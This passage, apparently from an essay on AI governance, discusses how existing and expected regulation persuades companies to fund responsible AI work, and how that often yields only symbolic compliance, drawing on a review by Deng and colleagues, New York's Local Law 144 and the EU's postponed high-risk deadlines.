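Laws can also influence companies before anyone enforces them. At least six of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed describe staff using existing or expected regulation to persuade managers to pay for responsible AI work. A manager who would reject fairness testing as an ethical extra may approve it as a condition of selling in Europe. The argument works best in companies that already have a legal or compliance department, because they are used to spending money to avoid legal risk.

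Findings on privacy offer some support for this. Privacy ranked highest in all four surveys in the review that compared practitioners' concerns about AI, and it is also the area where the law is strongest. Practitioners in several European countries said they had learned about privacy through the EU's data protection law. But privacy might have ranked high anyway, because it is an older and more familiar issue than fairness in AI.

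The interviews show that regulation helps staff win arguments about budgets, while New York's Local Law 144 produced few public audits even though it was in force. Both findings can hold because they measure different things, and the New York searches looked for documents that companies had to publish. A company could hire a compliance officer because of the law, and the officer could then establish that the law doesn't apply to the company.

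The review contains evidence that legal pressure often produces only paperwork. A few of its studies looked at finance, human resources and health care, where privacy and discrimination laws already apply. Organizations there often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely gave anyone the support or expertise to do it. Deng and colleagues call this "symbolic compliance" and compare it with Lauren Edelman's research on American employers, who responded to vague discrimination laws by creating personnel procedures. Courts then accepted the procedures as evidence of good faith, even where employers' treatment of workers had changed little. This resembles what Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, except that here the courts helped sustain it.

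Expected regulation therefore seems better at getting companies to create posts and committees than at ensuring that the people in them change anything. Its effect may also fade if lawmakers keep postponing deadlines. A team that won its budget by telling managers that the EU's high-risk rules would apply in August 2026 had to explain that year why the company should keep paying until December 2027. Researchers could find out how much of the spending depended on the deadline by comparing companies' staffing for this work before and after the EU announced the delay.
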